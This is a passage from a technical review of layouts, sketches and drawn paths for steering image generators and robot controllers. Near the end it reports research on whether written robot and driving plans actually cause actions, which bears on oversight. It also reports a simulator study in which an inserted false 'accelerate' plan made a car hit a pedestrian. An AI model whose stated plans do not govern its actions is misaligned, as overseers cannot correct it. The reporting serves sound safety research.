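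The predicted layout did barely better than text alone, but it failed for a different reason. Of its 23 failures, 20 involved objects that were missing, wrong or hard to recognise. The language model usually got direction right. On a separate set of 512 requests, all of its plans passed the checks, including the direction check. A layout can therefore be correct as a plan and still give the generator regions in which it has difficulty drawing the objects. Han and Zhang swapped the positions and sizes of the boxes between the two kinds of layout, but found no stable explanation.

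In a small test on 32 requests, success depended heavily on the shape of each phrase's region. Text alone succeeded on 27 requests, the compact squares on all 32, and long bands across the picture on 22. When both phrases covered the whole picture, which left their positions unspecified, only six requests succeeded, far fewer than with no separate phrases at all.

### Asking for the gap in words

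If spacing is the main benefit of a layout, a user could ask for it in words instead. In Han and Zhang's set of 288 requests, adding a sentence about the gap provided much of the benefit of a layout. They also tested that sentence together with a layout, and scored every picture against the 5% requirement, whether or not its instruction had mentioned the requirement.

| Layout | Successes with the original wording | Successes with the added sentence | Average change in the gap, in percentage points |
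|---|---|---|---|
| None (adapter, text only) | 126 | 233 | +6.4 |
| Regions 20% apart | 276 | 277 or 278 | +0.4 |
| Regions 1.25% apart | 46 | 66 | +1.8 |

With text alone, the sentence turned 110 failures into successes and three successes into failures. With the wide regions, it made almost no difference (the range in the table reflects one picture that could count either way). The generator may respond less to words once it has a layout. It could also be a ceiling effect, since the sentence had almost nothing left to fix. Of the 288 pictures, 276 already succeeded, and only one of the other 12 had the right objects in the right order but too small a gap.

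The tight regions help distinguish between these two explanations. Han and Zhang moved the same two squares inward until they nearly touched. The generator still drew the right objects in the right order in 276 pictures, but only 46 of these had the required gap. In the other 230, the gap was the only problem. That is more than twice the net 107 successes that the sentence had added with text alone. If the sentence had worked equally well here, the total would have risen from 46 to about 153. It rose to 66, with 30 successes gained and ten lost, so a shortage of failures to fix cannot explain the small gain.

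The gap was still possible with the tight regions, because an object doesn't have to fill its region. If each car had ended 2% of the picture's height short of its region's inner edge, the gap would have been 2 + 2 + 1.25 = 5.25%, which is wide enough. The difference from text alone also persisted when the required gap was 4% or 6%, and the measured gaps in the last column show the same pattern.

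A layout can therefore make a generator respond less to later text instructions. Someone who has drawn two boxes, finds the cars in them too close together and types "leave more space between them" may get almost the same picture back. Moving the boxes is more likely to work. The person may have wanted the objects side by side, in which case following the boxes is correct, but the generator receives no indication of which parts of a layout are deliberate.

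This finding comes from only one generator with one adapter, two objects per picture and one kind of added sentence. A later request about colour or lighting might work well. Moving the squares inward also changed their distance from the picture's edge, so the cause of the weak response is uncertain. The sentence may not have helped in the tight regions, since the lower bound on its effect was just below zero, although the difference from text alone was clear.

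The labels are another weakness, because a model, GPT-6.1-sol, judged the objects and drew the boxes on all 1,728 pictures. One person reviewed the 59 in which the model had found something wrong with an object. When a second model redrew the boxes, the verdict changed on two of 90 randomly chosen pictures and two of 30 near the pass mark. This suggests that the measurements are stable, but both models could make the same mistakes.

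### When the generator follows the plan and text still wins

The generator responds to changes in the layout, so a general insensitivity to its inputs doesn't explain its weak response to words. In the region swap described earlier, the objects changed places, and their overlap with the swapped layout was 0.834, nearly as high as the 0.866 before the swap.

Even so, a plan that controls the picture can produce a worse result than text, as it did in most of Han and Zhang's 18 pairs of small generators. The text in that study gave exact positions, as in "a blue square at x 11 y 20 size 7", so a plan could only present the same information in a different form. The two systems in each pair used the same total training compute, including that used to train the planner, the part that predicts the plan.

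The average overlap with the correct picture was 0.738 from direct text and 0.722 from predicted plans. Correcting the positions and sizes in the plans raised it to 0.752. The comparison splits into two parts:

plan − text = (corrected plan − text) − (corrected plan − predicted plan)

−0.016 = 0.014 − 0.030.

An accurate plan gave an overlap 0.014 higher than text did, but the planner's errors lowered the overlap by 0.030. Corrections of the same size taken from other scenes raised it by only about 0.003, so the improvement came from correcting the actual errors, not from merely changing the plan. A person who supplied accurate boxes would avoid the planner's errors, but in this setting would gain at most 0.014 over text.

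Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Plan, Not the Decoder*, found a larger benefit from good boxes in GoT-R1, a model that writes a plan with box coordinates and then draws the picture. About 94% of the pictures matched the relation in the plan, but the plan was wrong for roughly one request in five. The plans were right about 98% of the time when a request used "on the left of", but only about 54% of the time when Gonuguntla rephrased the same arrangement with "on the right of".

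Replacing GoT-R1's plans with correct ones that had large, well-separated boxes raised the share of pictures with the right relation from 75.0% to 88.3%. Correct plans whose boxes overlapped as much as the model's own raised it only to 78.0%, which could be chance. Moving the boxes apart helped only until their centres were about a fifth of the picture apart. In a larger version of GoT-R1, which wrote better plans, the same replacement raised the share only from 86.3% to 92.7%. Boxes supplied by a person therefore help most where the model's own planning is weak.

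GoT-R1 also follows the plan more closely than the instruction. When Gonuguntla swapped two colours in the plan but not in the instruction, the share of correct colours fell from 79% to 56%. Removing the plan made objects disappear from many pictures, because training with plans had left the model unable to work from the instruction alone. Removing the plan from such a model is therefore a poor test of how well text alone can guide a generator, so Han and Zhang trained separate text-only generators instead.

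When a plan's boxes and its written description arranged the objects differently, the model sometimes drew an object twice or fused two into one, as in a hybrid of a man and a giraffe. Anyone who moves a box should also change or delete the words that describe its old position.

### Scoring the right object in the right place

The swapped boxes also exposed a fault in the common practice of scoring pictures by asking a vision-language model a question such as "Is the cat on the left of the dog?" After Gonuguntla swapped the boxes, the share of pictures in which an object detector found the requested relation fell from 75.0% to 47.7%. The score from one such vision-language model, BLIP, rose from 61.8% to 68.1%, even though many of the arrangements were now reversed. On individual pictures, the detector agreed with most human judges 81% of the time and BLIP only 57%, close to chance.

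*Benchmarking Layout-Guided Diffusion Models through Unified Semantic-Spatial Evaluation* (Parolari, Faccioli and Ballan, 2026) scores content and position separately. For content, a question-answering model checks whether the picture matches the instruction. For position, a detector looks for each described object, and the program compares the detector's most confident box with the requested one. It checks whether the boxes' overlap (intersection over union) reaches each threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then takes the area under the resulting curve. An object with an overlap of 0.6 passes every threshold up to 0.6 and fails the rest, which gives an area of about 0.6, so the position score is close to the average overlap.

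Separate scores show whether a generator drew the wrong thing or put the right thing in the wrong place. The content score may be less reliable when the instruction describes a spatial relation, because it relies on the same kind of question that gave misleading results in Gonuguntla's BLIP test, though Parolari and colleagues use a later model, BLIP-2.

### Layouts described only in words

Most people who use a commercial image model describe the arrangement in words. *BizGenEval* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for slides, charts, web pages, posters and scientific figures, using detailed instructions based on real designs. A vision-language model answered ten easy and ten hard yes-or-no questions about each picture. Each set of ten was scored out of 100, with 20 points deducted per error, so five errors gave a score of zero.

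| Model | Layout score, hard questions | Layout score, easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 72.2 | 91.2 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 68.4 | 91.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 67.6 | 89.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 51.6 | 84.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 10.4 | 51.2 |

The scoring makes the models look worse than a plain percentage would. Nano Banana Pro's score of 72.2 corresponds to at least 1.4 errors per ten hard questions, and Qwen-Image's 10.4 to at least 4.5. The errors often involve exact position. In one example, the instruction asked for each panel's label to be strictly inside the top-left corner of its frame, and all three models shown failed to do this.

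Han and Zhang also used Qwen-Image, which put two objects in the right order almost every time. It scores 0.87 out of 1 on GenEval, an older test of simple scenes, but fails badly on a detailed page. Strong text-only results on toy cars therefore don't carry over to a crowded poster, where a layout may help much more. *BizGenEval* doesn't test that, because none of its models received regions.

Rewording the instructions has had mixed results. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports that GPT-Image-2.5's strict overall score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the instructions, but the image model's spatial and three-dimensional reasoning barely improved. Han and Zhang's added sentence worked much better, perhaps because it specified one simple, measurable thing.

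### Boxes for general-purpose models

A user can also write coordinates into the instruction itself. *ConsistCompose* (2025) places them in a tag right after the phrase they apply to. In "a hiker wears a backpack", for example, the tag after "backpack" contains 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, the left, top, right and bottom edges of its box as fractions of the picture. The model needs no extra layer, but it has to learn what the numbers mean.

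The coordinate format matters too. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) observes that distances measured from the centre of the picture carried over to unfamiliar sizes better than positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In its examples, a user can rearrange a design by editing the coordinates. MOSS-Image then generates the whole picture again without using the old one, so the parts the user left alone may change.

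Most people find it easier to draw boxes on a picture than to type their coordinates. In *Canvas-to-Image*, Dalva, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave image models a blank canvas with labelled boxes drawn on it, and a language model graded how well each result followed the boxes on a scale from 1 to 5. Google's Nano Banana, a commercial model from 2025, scored 3.75, and Qwen-Image-Edit scored 3.81. These models often ignored the boxes or copied them and their labels into the finished picture, apparently treating them as content.

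Dalva and colleagues then trained Qwen-Image-Edit on such canvases, and its score rose to 4.84 with no loss of picture quality. CreatiDesign, a system built for layouts, also scored 4.84. Both models had been trained on the dataset behind the test, which gave them an advantage over Nano Banana. Still, the improvement over the untrained Qwen-Image-Edit shows that a general-purpose model can learn to follow drawn boxes without changes to its architecture.

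## Drawn paths, goal sketches and waypoints for robots

People can direct a robot arm with the same kinds of drawings that direct an image generator. A *goal sketch* shows how the scene should look when the robot has finished, and a drawn path shows how the gripper should move. A path with only a few points is a list of *waypoints*, positions the robot should pass through. The robot's controller is a trained neural network conditioned on the drawing, so the robot can still depart from it.

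Two teams from Google DeepMind and partner institutions generated their training drawings from recorded robot movements. Both used the recordings used to train RT-1, an earlier controller that follows written instructions. People had made these recordings by remotely operating a robot through simple kitchen tasks, such as opening drawers and moving cans.

### Paths recovered from recordings

In *RT-Trajectory*, Gu, Kirmani and colleagues (2024) generated a path for each of about 73,000 of these recordings, like one a person might have drawn beforehand. The robot had logged its gripper's 3D position at every time step. The researchers knew where the camera was and how its lens projects a scene, so they could calculate which pixel each position falls on. A program then joined the pixels with straight lines on a blank image.

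A plain line doesn't show which way to move along it or how high the gripper should be, so the program put this information into the colour:

red = (t + 1) / T

green = (h − lowest h) / (highest h − lowest h)

Here t is the time step, T is the number of steps and h is the gripper's height. The line gets redder towards the end of the movement and greener where the gripper is higher.

The program also marked where the gripper took hold of something or let go. The recordings contain both the commanded and the measured finger positions. If the command is to close and the fingers stop early, there is probably an object between them. A green circle marks where this state begins, and a blue circle marks where it ends.

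The controller receives the path and recent camera images, but no written instruction. Gu and colleagues tested it on seven skills that the recordings didn't contain, including folding a towel, turning a swivel chair and picking something up from a chair. They drew the paths on pictures from the robot's camera and ran 64 trials with each controller.

| Input to the controller | Success on unseen skills |
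|---|---|
| Path coloured for time and height | 67% |
| Path coloured for time only | 50% |
| Photograph of the finished scene | 26% |
| Written instruction (RT-1) | 16.7% |
| Written instruction (RT-2) | 11.1% |

The gap is probably large because a new task can involve a familiar movement. "Fold the towel" is unlike any instruction in the training data, but the arm moves much as it does when picking something up and putting it down. The researchers checked this with the discrete Fréchet distance, which is roughly the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other. The movement for putting fruit into a tall bowl resembled some recordings of moving one object near another. Many other new movements had no close match, and even a close match could be a few centimetres off in height, enough to miss a grasp.

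The controllers also received different amounts of help in the comparison. Whoever draws a path has already worked out how to do the task, while RT-1 and RT-2 had to generate the movement without a path. The gap of about 50 points therefore measures the value of showing a robot the movement, and it would probably be smaller with a controller that generalized better to new instructions. Still, the drawn path let the robot do new tasks without new training data.

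### Following a rough path loosely

A robot can follow a path without a learned controller, because a conventional planner can calculate the joint angles that put the gripper exactly on each point. Gu and colleagues compared such a planner with their learned controller on paths from two sources. Videos of a person's hand doing the task gave wobbly lines, and code written by a language model gave straight, precise ones.

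| Source of the path | Task | Exact planner | Learned controller (time and height) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a hand | Picking up an object | 42% | 100% |
| Video of a hand | Opening a drawer | 0% | 90% |
| Language model's code | Picking up an object | 83% | 89% |
| Language model's code | Opening a drawer | 71% | 60% |

The two methods did about equally well with precise paths, but the learned controller did far better with rough ones, because it also uses the camera images and can turn the gripper to suit the object. In one trial, it failed to open a drawer by the handle, then gripped and pulled the drawer's edge instead, which wasn't part of the path.

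This freedom is a drawback when the exact path matters. If a person draws a detour around a vase, the controller tries to follow it but may deviate. Gu and colleagues note that users can't yet mark the parts of a path that the robot must follow strictly.

### Sketching the finished scene

Sundaresan and colleagues trained the robot controller RT-Sketch on about 80,000 recordings, each paired with a sketch of its last camera image. One person drew 500 of these sketches by hand, and a network that turns photographs into line drawings produced the rest. The network first learned from 1,000 photographs with five drawings each. Training measured its error against the closest of the five, so that a valid drawing in another style wouldn't count as a mistake. The researchers then adapted the network using the 500 hand-drawn sketches. The controller's training data also included coloured sketches,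 edge maps and unaltered photographs, to prepare it for drawings with more or less detail.

On six ordinary skills, each tested in 15 scenes, people rated RT-Sketch about as highly as the language-driven RT-1. The exception was standing a can or bottle upright, where the written instruction worked better than the sketch. RT-Sketch tended to put the object in the right place but leave it lying down, while RT-1 stood it up.

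Another 15 scenes tested unclear instructions. In some, the instruction was to move an apple near an orange when there were several oranges. Others used "move left apple near orange" or "complete the rainbow". On average, the objects ended up 4.45 pixels from their intended positions with sketches and 8.03 with language. Raters gave sketches scores 2.4 times as high for achieving the goal and 2.8 times as high for the arrangement. Only the case with several oranges is ambiguous, though. "Left apple" is clear, but RT-1 hadn't been trained on such qualifiers, and a controller that handles language better could remove that part of the sketches' advantage.

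The test with distracting objects compared sketches with photographs of the goal, in scenes with five to nine irrelevant objects added. The robot given photographs often kept picking up and putting down the wrong object, and it retried excessively in 67% of trials, against 13% for RT-Sketch. Its average position error was 7.95 pixels, against 4.78 for RT-Sketch. This is good evidence that a sketch is a better goal than a photograph in a cluttered scene, but the test didn't include language instructions, so it doesn't show whether they would have worked as well.

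The way people made the sketches also affected the robot's error. For moving one object near another, the error was 3.49 pixels when they traced the lines over a photograph and 7.21 when they drew freehand beside one. The main comparison reports the same 3.49 for RT-Sketch, so it evidently used traced sketches. RT-1's error on this task was 5.43, so a freehand sketch may have been less precise than a sentence. The freehand figure comes from only five trials, but it fits the pattern in image generation, where systems that work well with traced outlines often handle freehand scenes poorly.

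### MolmoAct's plan and the user's trace

RT-Trajectory and RT-Sketch replace the instruction with a drawing. MolmoAct, by Lee and colleagues, takes an instruction and plans its own path, which the user can override by drawing a trace. It produces its output in three stages.

MolmoAct first describes the depth of the scene with 100 codes, each chosen from a set of 128. A separate network produces these codes by compressing a depth map, and MolmoAct learns to predict them from an ordinary camera image. It then outputs a trace of one to five points, with coordinates from 0 to 255. The first point is the gripper's current position, and the others mark where it should go next. Finally, MolmoAct outputs the action tokens, the step numbers that specify the next movement.

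With I for the image, T for the instruction, d for the depth tokens, τ for the trace and a for the action, the probability of the whole output is

p(d, τ, a | I, T) = p(d | I, T) × p(τ | I, T, d) × p(a | I, T, d, τ).

Each of the three factors is itself a product over single tokens, since the model writes one token at a time and each depends on those before it. The depth factor, for example, is

p(d | I, T) = p(d₁ | I, T) × p(d₂ | I, T, d₁) × … × p(d₁₀₂ | I, T, d₁, …, d₁₀₁),

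with 102 tokens because a start marker and an end marker surround the 100 codes. The formula lets the trace influence the action, but whether a model's own plan really governs its movements is a separate question.

A user's trace enters by a different route. The program paints the line onto the camera image, giving a new image I⁺, and the model goes straight to the action:

p(a | I⁺, T) = p(a₁ | I⁺, T) × p(a₂ | I⁺, T, a₁) × …

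To let people steer MolmoAct with a drawn path, Lee and colleagues trained it on 10.5 million examples with the recorded path drawn on the image, the same number they used for its three-stage planning. When a person steers, the model therefore skips generating its own trace and depth tokens.

### The trial with two bowls

The main evidence that a trace steers MolmoAct better than words comes from an experiment with a clean bowl and a dirty bowl. Lee and colleagues adapted the model with demonstrations of picking up each bowl. Half of the demonstrations took a detour, so the model would learn to link different paths with different movements. In each trial, the robot received a deliberately ambiguous instruction and planned a path to one bowl. The task was then to redirect it to the other bowl, either with a trace of five points or with a new instruction from one of ten participants.

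Each method had 15 trials. The 75% success rate with traces and the lower rate with words are both averages of partial scores, while the trial-by-trial results show what the robot did.

| Furthest point reached | Score | Drawn trace | Participants' words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted the right bowl | 1 | 7 trials | 2 trials |
| Grasped it without lifting it | 0.85 | 2 trials | 2 trials |
| Moved towards it | 0.5 | 5 trials | 5 trials |
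| None of these | 0 | 1 trial | 6 trials |

Even with a trace, the robot completed the task in fewer than half of the trials. But it scored higher with a trace than with words in eight of the 15 paired trials and lower in none, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

The trial is less conclusive about language in general. The participants' instructions had to differ from the phrases used in training, and both instructions that worked completely contained the words "dirty" and "bowl". With "Pick up the dirty container", the arm moved in the right direction but got no further. A user who knew which words the model had learned would have done better. The results also list the dirty bowl as the target for both "the bowl with tissue" and "the bowl without tissue", so one of these instructions may have described the wrong bowl.

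The choice of model mattered nearly as much as the choice between words and drawing. With the same instructions, another model, π₀-FAST, averaged 13%, against MolmoAct's 41%. The comparison also covered only one task, in which the only decision was which of two objects to pick up. Drawing a trace and pointing are both well suited to that decision.

### Editing the plan between steps

A single line describes a long task poorly. To pour tea, a robot has to grasp the pot, carry it to the cup, tilt it and level it again, and these movements would overlap in one drawing. *Action-Sketcher* (Tan, Co and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into subtasks and makes a new drawing for each. A box marks the object, points mark places such as the handle and the spout, and arrows show where to move. Unlike a path, a curved arrow can also specify a rotation, such as the tilt for pouring.

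The model makes these drawings itself, and a person can pause the robot and correct them before it acts. Human help should matter most at this stage, because Tan and colleagues traced 61% of the system's failures to faulty drawings. With corrections, the share of subtasks completed rose from 52% to 75% for tidying a table, from 67% to 85.5% for picking up and placing objects, and from 27.6% to 44% for pouring tea. The paper describes the corrected results as near perfect, which is too generous, because the robot still failed more than half of the tea-pouring subtasks. It also doesn't compare the edits with spoken corrections at the same moments, so part of the gain may come from having a person check each step.

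Checking an existing drawing is less work than making one. Small errors in the edits shouldn't matter much, because the researchers shifted the boxes and points slightly at random during training so that the controller would tolerate imprecise drawings.

### Steering while the arm moves

A person can also correct a robot's movement directly. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) presents Token Steering, which lets users nudge a robot with six keys, for left, right, forward, back, up and down. The method needs no extra training and works with π₀-FAST, which plans ten time steps of movement at once and outputs them as tokens.

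The method relies on the order of these tokens. For each joint, π₀-FAST converts the ten planned velocities A₀ to A₉ into coefficients

Âₖ = Σ Aₜ × cos((π / 10) × (t + ½) × k), summed over t = 0 to 9.

For k = 0, every cosine is 1, so the coefficient is the sum of the velocities, which determines how far the joint moves overall. Coefficients with higher k describe finer changes. If a joint moves at a constant speed of 0.2, for example, the first coefficient is 2 and the others are 0 because their cosines cancel out. The model generates the coefficients in order, so its first tokens set the general direction and the later ones refine it.

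When the user presses a key, the program converts the direction into joint velocities, encodes them in the same way and puts the first few tokens at the start of the model's output. The model then generates the rest. In a test with four blocks around a bowl, inserting one token sent the arm to the intended block in 38% of trials, not far above the 25% expected by chance. Inserting two or four sent it there every time. But with more tokens, the arm took less direct routes and tended to overshoot, because the model had less of the movement left to refine. When Chan and Kao inserted the tokens at later positions, the robot still put a block in the bowl, but it was less likely to be the block the user had chosen.

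Seven people then used the keys on two household tasks. When the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it, success rose from 10.0% without steering to 72.5% with it, and the median time fell from 74 to 42 seconds. In the second task, the robot had to swap two sponges between plates, using a third plate to hold one of them temporarily. The score, which counts each of the three necessary moves as a third of a success, rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. π₀-FAST has no memory of what it has already moved, so the robot never completed the swap without a user keeping track of the moves.

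A drawn path is a plan that the user can finish and check before the robot starts, and perhaps reuse. Token Steering has no such plan, so the user has to watch the whole time, but can respond to problems that nobody could have drawn in advance, such as a slipping sponge or a jammed drawer. Chan and Kao compared steering only with the robot working alone, so the large gains reflect the user's continuous attention as well as the method. They expect that direct control with the same keys would have slammed the drawer, which the model closed gently, but a trial of direct control would be needed to show how much the model contributed.

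### Depth

A flat drawing can't fix a position in space. In a simple camera, a point that lies X to the side, Y up and Z away appears at

u = f × X / Z and v = f × Y / Z,

where f depends on the lens. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves u and v unchanged, so a pixel corresponds to a whole line of possible positions. A stroke towards the top of the picture can mean "lift" or "reach further away". Given a path without height colouring, the robot in one of Gu and colleagues' examples pushed an object away from the camera when it should have lifted it. With height colouring, it lifted the object, but the colouring requires the person to supply heights as well as a line.

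MolmoAct has a similar problem when a person steers it. Lee and colleagues report that the arm often follows the trace within the picture but drifts towards or away from the camera. They suggest using the skipped depth tokens to turn the trace into a three-dimensional path.

In *Sketch-to-Skill*, Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues convert flat drawings into three-dimensional paths for training a robot. The robot follows these paths to collect its first demonstrations, learns from them and then improves by trial and error. It reached about 96% of the performance of a system trained on demonstrations that people gave by remote control. This use of drawings is attractive for tasks the robot will repeat many times, because it can correct errors in depth during practice.

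Depth is a much smaller problem for robots that travel across a floor. Their position has only two dimensions, so a line on a floor plan can specify the whole route. Sundaresan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Porfirio and colleagues as evidence that sketches are useful in navigation compared with language commands alone. That doesn't show that sketches help as much with grasping, where a few centimetres of height can determine whether the grasp succeeds. Waypoints on a map also don't specify timing, so a delivery robot could pass through every point in the right order and still block a doorway while people are trying to leave.

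### Moving objects and force

A path refers to the scene as it was when someone drew it. If the cup moves after a person draws a line to it, the line still ends where the cup was. Gu and colleagues arranged the objects to match the original picture before each trial, so their results don't show how well the controller handles such changes. A controller that also uses the current image may correct for a small shift, but after a large one it can't both follow the line and reach the cup.

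Redrawing is the obvious remedy. MolmoAct accepts a new trace at every time step, but a user would soon tire of drawing that many. Action-Sketcher can make a new drawing when a subtask ends, something goes wrong or a person intervenes. It has to recognise these moments itself, and Tan and colleagues attribute 12% of its failures to switching wrongly between planning and acting.

Drawings also leave out force. A green circle on an RT-Trajectory path shows where the gripper should close, but the circle is the same for an egg and a tin of beans. An arrow can show which way to push but not how hard. The controller has to infer the force from its observations and training, and a written instruction such as "gently, it's full" may help more than a better drawing.

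## Robots whose actions do not follow the plan or the instruction

Many robot controllers produce a plan before the robot moves. MolmoAct, for example, predicts a trace, and other models write a few sentences about the scene and the next step. Developers often present such plans as a means of oversight because a person can read and correct them, but a correction only helps if the plan causes the action. A robot could instead choose its movement directly from the camera image and produce a plausible plan alongside it, and then editing the plan would not affect the movement.

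### Agreement and causation

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in self-driving cars. The planner writes a plan with a description of the scene, a reason for the next move and a manoeuvre such as "turn right", then outputs waypoints for the car. The plan is *behaviourally faithful* if the description, reason, manoeuvre and waypoints agree with one another and with the camera image. It is *mechanistically faithful* if changing the plan changes the waypoints to match. Recordings are enough to check behavioural faithfulness, but checking mechanistic faithfulness requires changing the plan and observing the waypoints.

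Under their strict definition, the scene can affect the action only through the plan. If someone overwrites the manoeuvre with "turn right", then

p(waypoints | do(manoeuvre = turn right), scene) = p(waypoints | manoeuvre = turn right).

Here "do" marks a value that somebody imposed on the model. The right-hand side omits the scene because the scene no longer makes a difference. Taken literally, this is too strict, since a car has to see the road to turn right safely. To steer the car, a person only needs it to turn right when the plan specifies a right turn, and the car can use the camera for the details.

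The study uses a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to test five pairs for agreement, checking, for example, whether the waypoints carry out the manoeuvre. A plan counts as consistent only if all five pass. On a sample of 100 plans, Gemini matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Foutter and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, on Gemini's verdicts and used it to reward consistent plans during training.

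On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 43.4% of plans were fully consistent when training rewarded only accurate waypoints. When training also used Pinocchio, the share rose to 61.4% and the average waypoint error grew by about 4%. Gemini scored this test too, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's particular judgements.

Foutter and colleagues changed the scene without altering the plan, using Gemini to paint a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both its reasoning and its waypoints 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model. They call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the percentages correspond to five scenes against three. They also acknowledge that a planner could pass every consistency check and still compute its waypoints without using the plan.

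### Replacing the written plan

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the written plans of several driving models in a simulator and kept the other inputs fixed. As a control, they fed each model's own plan back in by the same method, which changed nothing.

One of these models, ORION, appeared to follow its plans in recordings. At speeds of 2 to 4 metres per second, its actions matched 96.5% of plans to accelerate and 85.7% of plans to slow down. But the plans and actions agreed because both depended on the same camera images, and the meaning of the plans had little to do with it. Of the plans the researchers wrote by hand, only an order to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual. They also took a plan that ORION had produced while braking and inserted it at every step on an empty road, which shortened the predicted movement over the next three seconds by an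 average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres.

Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its actions often matched its plans less well, but a false plan about a car ahead made it travel 20.1 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds. A person who edits the plan can therefore control how the car drives, and can even cause an accident. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a plan to accelerate on the grounds that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials. Without the edit, it always stopped. The same plan had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because the simulator's images differ from Alpamayo's training data.

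Correct plans can also prevent accidents. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to detect when Alpamayo's reasoning was going wrong and steer it towards better wording. This cut the collision rate by 30.4% in a set of difficult simulated scenes.

For robot arms, the effect of changing the plan seems to depend on which part changes. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new plan before every ten movement steps. In LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks, they swapped object names in the instruction, the plan or both.

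| Instruction | Written plan | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |
| Wrong objects | Generated from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |

The wrong instruction lowered performance by 85.8 percentage points, and a correct plan recovered 47.8 of them. The plan clearly influenced the movement, but Trinh and colleagues had predicted that it would recover nearly all of the loss.

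Karnik and colleagues found that correcting other mistakes in the same model, such as a claim that the gripper was already holding an object, had much less effect. The share of correct claims about the grasp rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the robot's success rate barely changed. The two results are compatible because all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so the robot needs language to identify the right object. The camera, however, already shows whether the gripper is holding something.

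### When the instruction names a different object

A robot may also fail to follow the instruction itself. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four controllers, or *policies*. Two of them, π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7, are vision-language-action models. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, also learn to predict how the scene will change. The researchers tested in the ten simulated scenes of LIBERO-Object and in six scenes with real robots. In each scene, they changed only the instruction, so that it named another object within reach.

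| Setting | Model | Success with the newly named object | Success with the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π₀.₅ | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π₀.₅ | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% |

With the original instructions, all four models succeeded in more than 98% of the simulated trials. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that a robot is following its instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports a similar pattern for π₀.₅, which did the newly requested task 13.2% of the time and the old task 60.9%. A correction based on what the robot would do from vision alone raised the success rate on the new task only to 21.7%.

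The models still contained information about the new instruction. In all four models, a new instruction changed the intermediate movement predictions, even though the arm usually still went to the old object. Jiang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal features of π₀.₅ and GR00T, and it identified the newly named object almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence, because the classifier used the features of the instruction's own words.

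When robots ignore instructions, the likely cause is training data that pairs each scene with a single task, which lets a model succeed without using the words. Tests with unrelated sentences support this. With a random sentence as its instruction, π₀.₅ still completed the original task 64.9% of the time in LIBERO-Object, where the scene is enough to identify the task. In LIBERO-Goal it did so 11.7% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the ten tasks.

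A robot's failure to follow instructions matters most when someone needs to interrupt it. *DeRail* (2026) reports that a policy often kept moving when the instruction changed to "remain still" partway through a task, even after extra training on that instruction. Newer models may do better. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), a robot withdrew its right arm and finished with its left when the instruction changed, whereas earlier and weaker versions had often continued the original movement. The problem is therefore probably not inherent in instructing robots through language.

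### What the policies rely on instead

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked connections inside π₀.₅ to find out which inputs it needs. When the part that generates movements had no access to the picture, the success rate fell to between 0% and 4% on four sets of tasks. Blocking its access to the instruction made almost no difference on three of the four, including LIBERO-Goal, where the success rate was 96.0% before and 96.5% after.

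π₀.₅ needs language to do this well on LIBERO-Goal, even though it may appear to ignore it. The instruction also affects the robot's movements indirectly, because π₀.₅ mixes information from the words into its image features at an earlier stage. When Shi and colleagues blocked both the direct and indirect routes, success on LIBERO-Goal fell to 10.5%, again close to guessing. Without language, the model still succeeded 46.0% of the time on LIBERO-Object and 71.5% of the time on a set of longer tasks.

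Jiang and colleagues found that the instruction's words supply only about a quarter of the input to π₀.₅'s movements in LIBERO. Their method probably understates the effect of language, because it counts anything that arrives through the picture features as visual, including what the words contribute by the indirect route.

Shi and colleagues also hid parts of the picture. π₀.₅ depended most on seeing the target object, and painting over it with background lowered average success by about 76 points. Hiding the gripper also lowered success sharply, but hiding the rest of the arm had much less effect. Hiding the background lowered success too, which suggests that the policy uses the layout of the whole scene. These cues help with grasping, but they can also lead the policy to repeat a familiar movement when it sees a familiar scene.

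By contrast, OpenVLA, another model in the study, failed completely when the part that generates movements had no access to the text. But the blocked text included a fixed question as well as the instruction, so the failure doesn't show that OpenVLA closely follows the instruction's meaning.

### Why drawn paths may be different

These experiments all test language, so their results may not apply to drawn paths. A trace on the camera image enters through the visual features that π₀.₅ relies on most. In the training data, every recording of a scene may come with the same instruction, but a trace taken from a recording shows that particular movement, including any detour, so a model has more to gain from using the trace.

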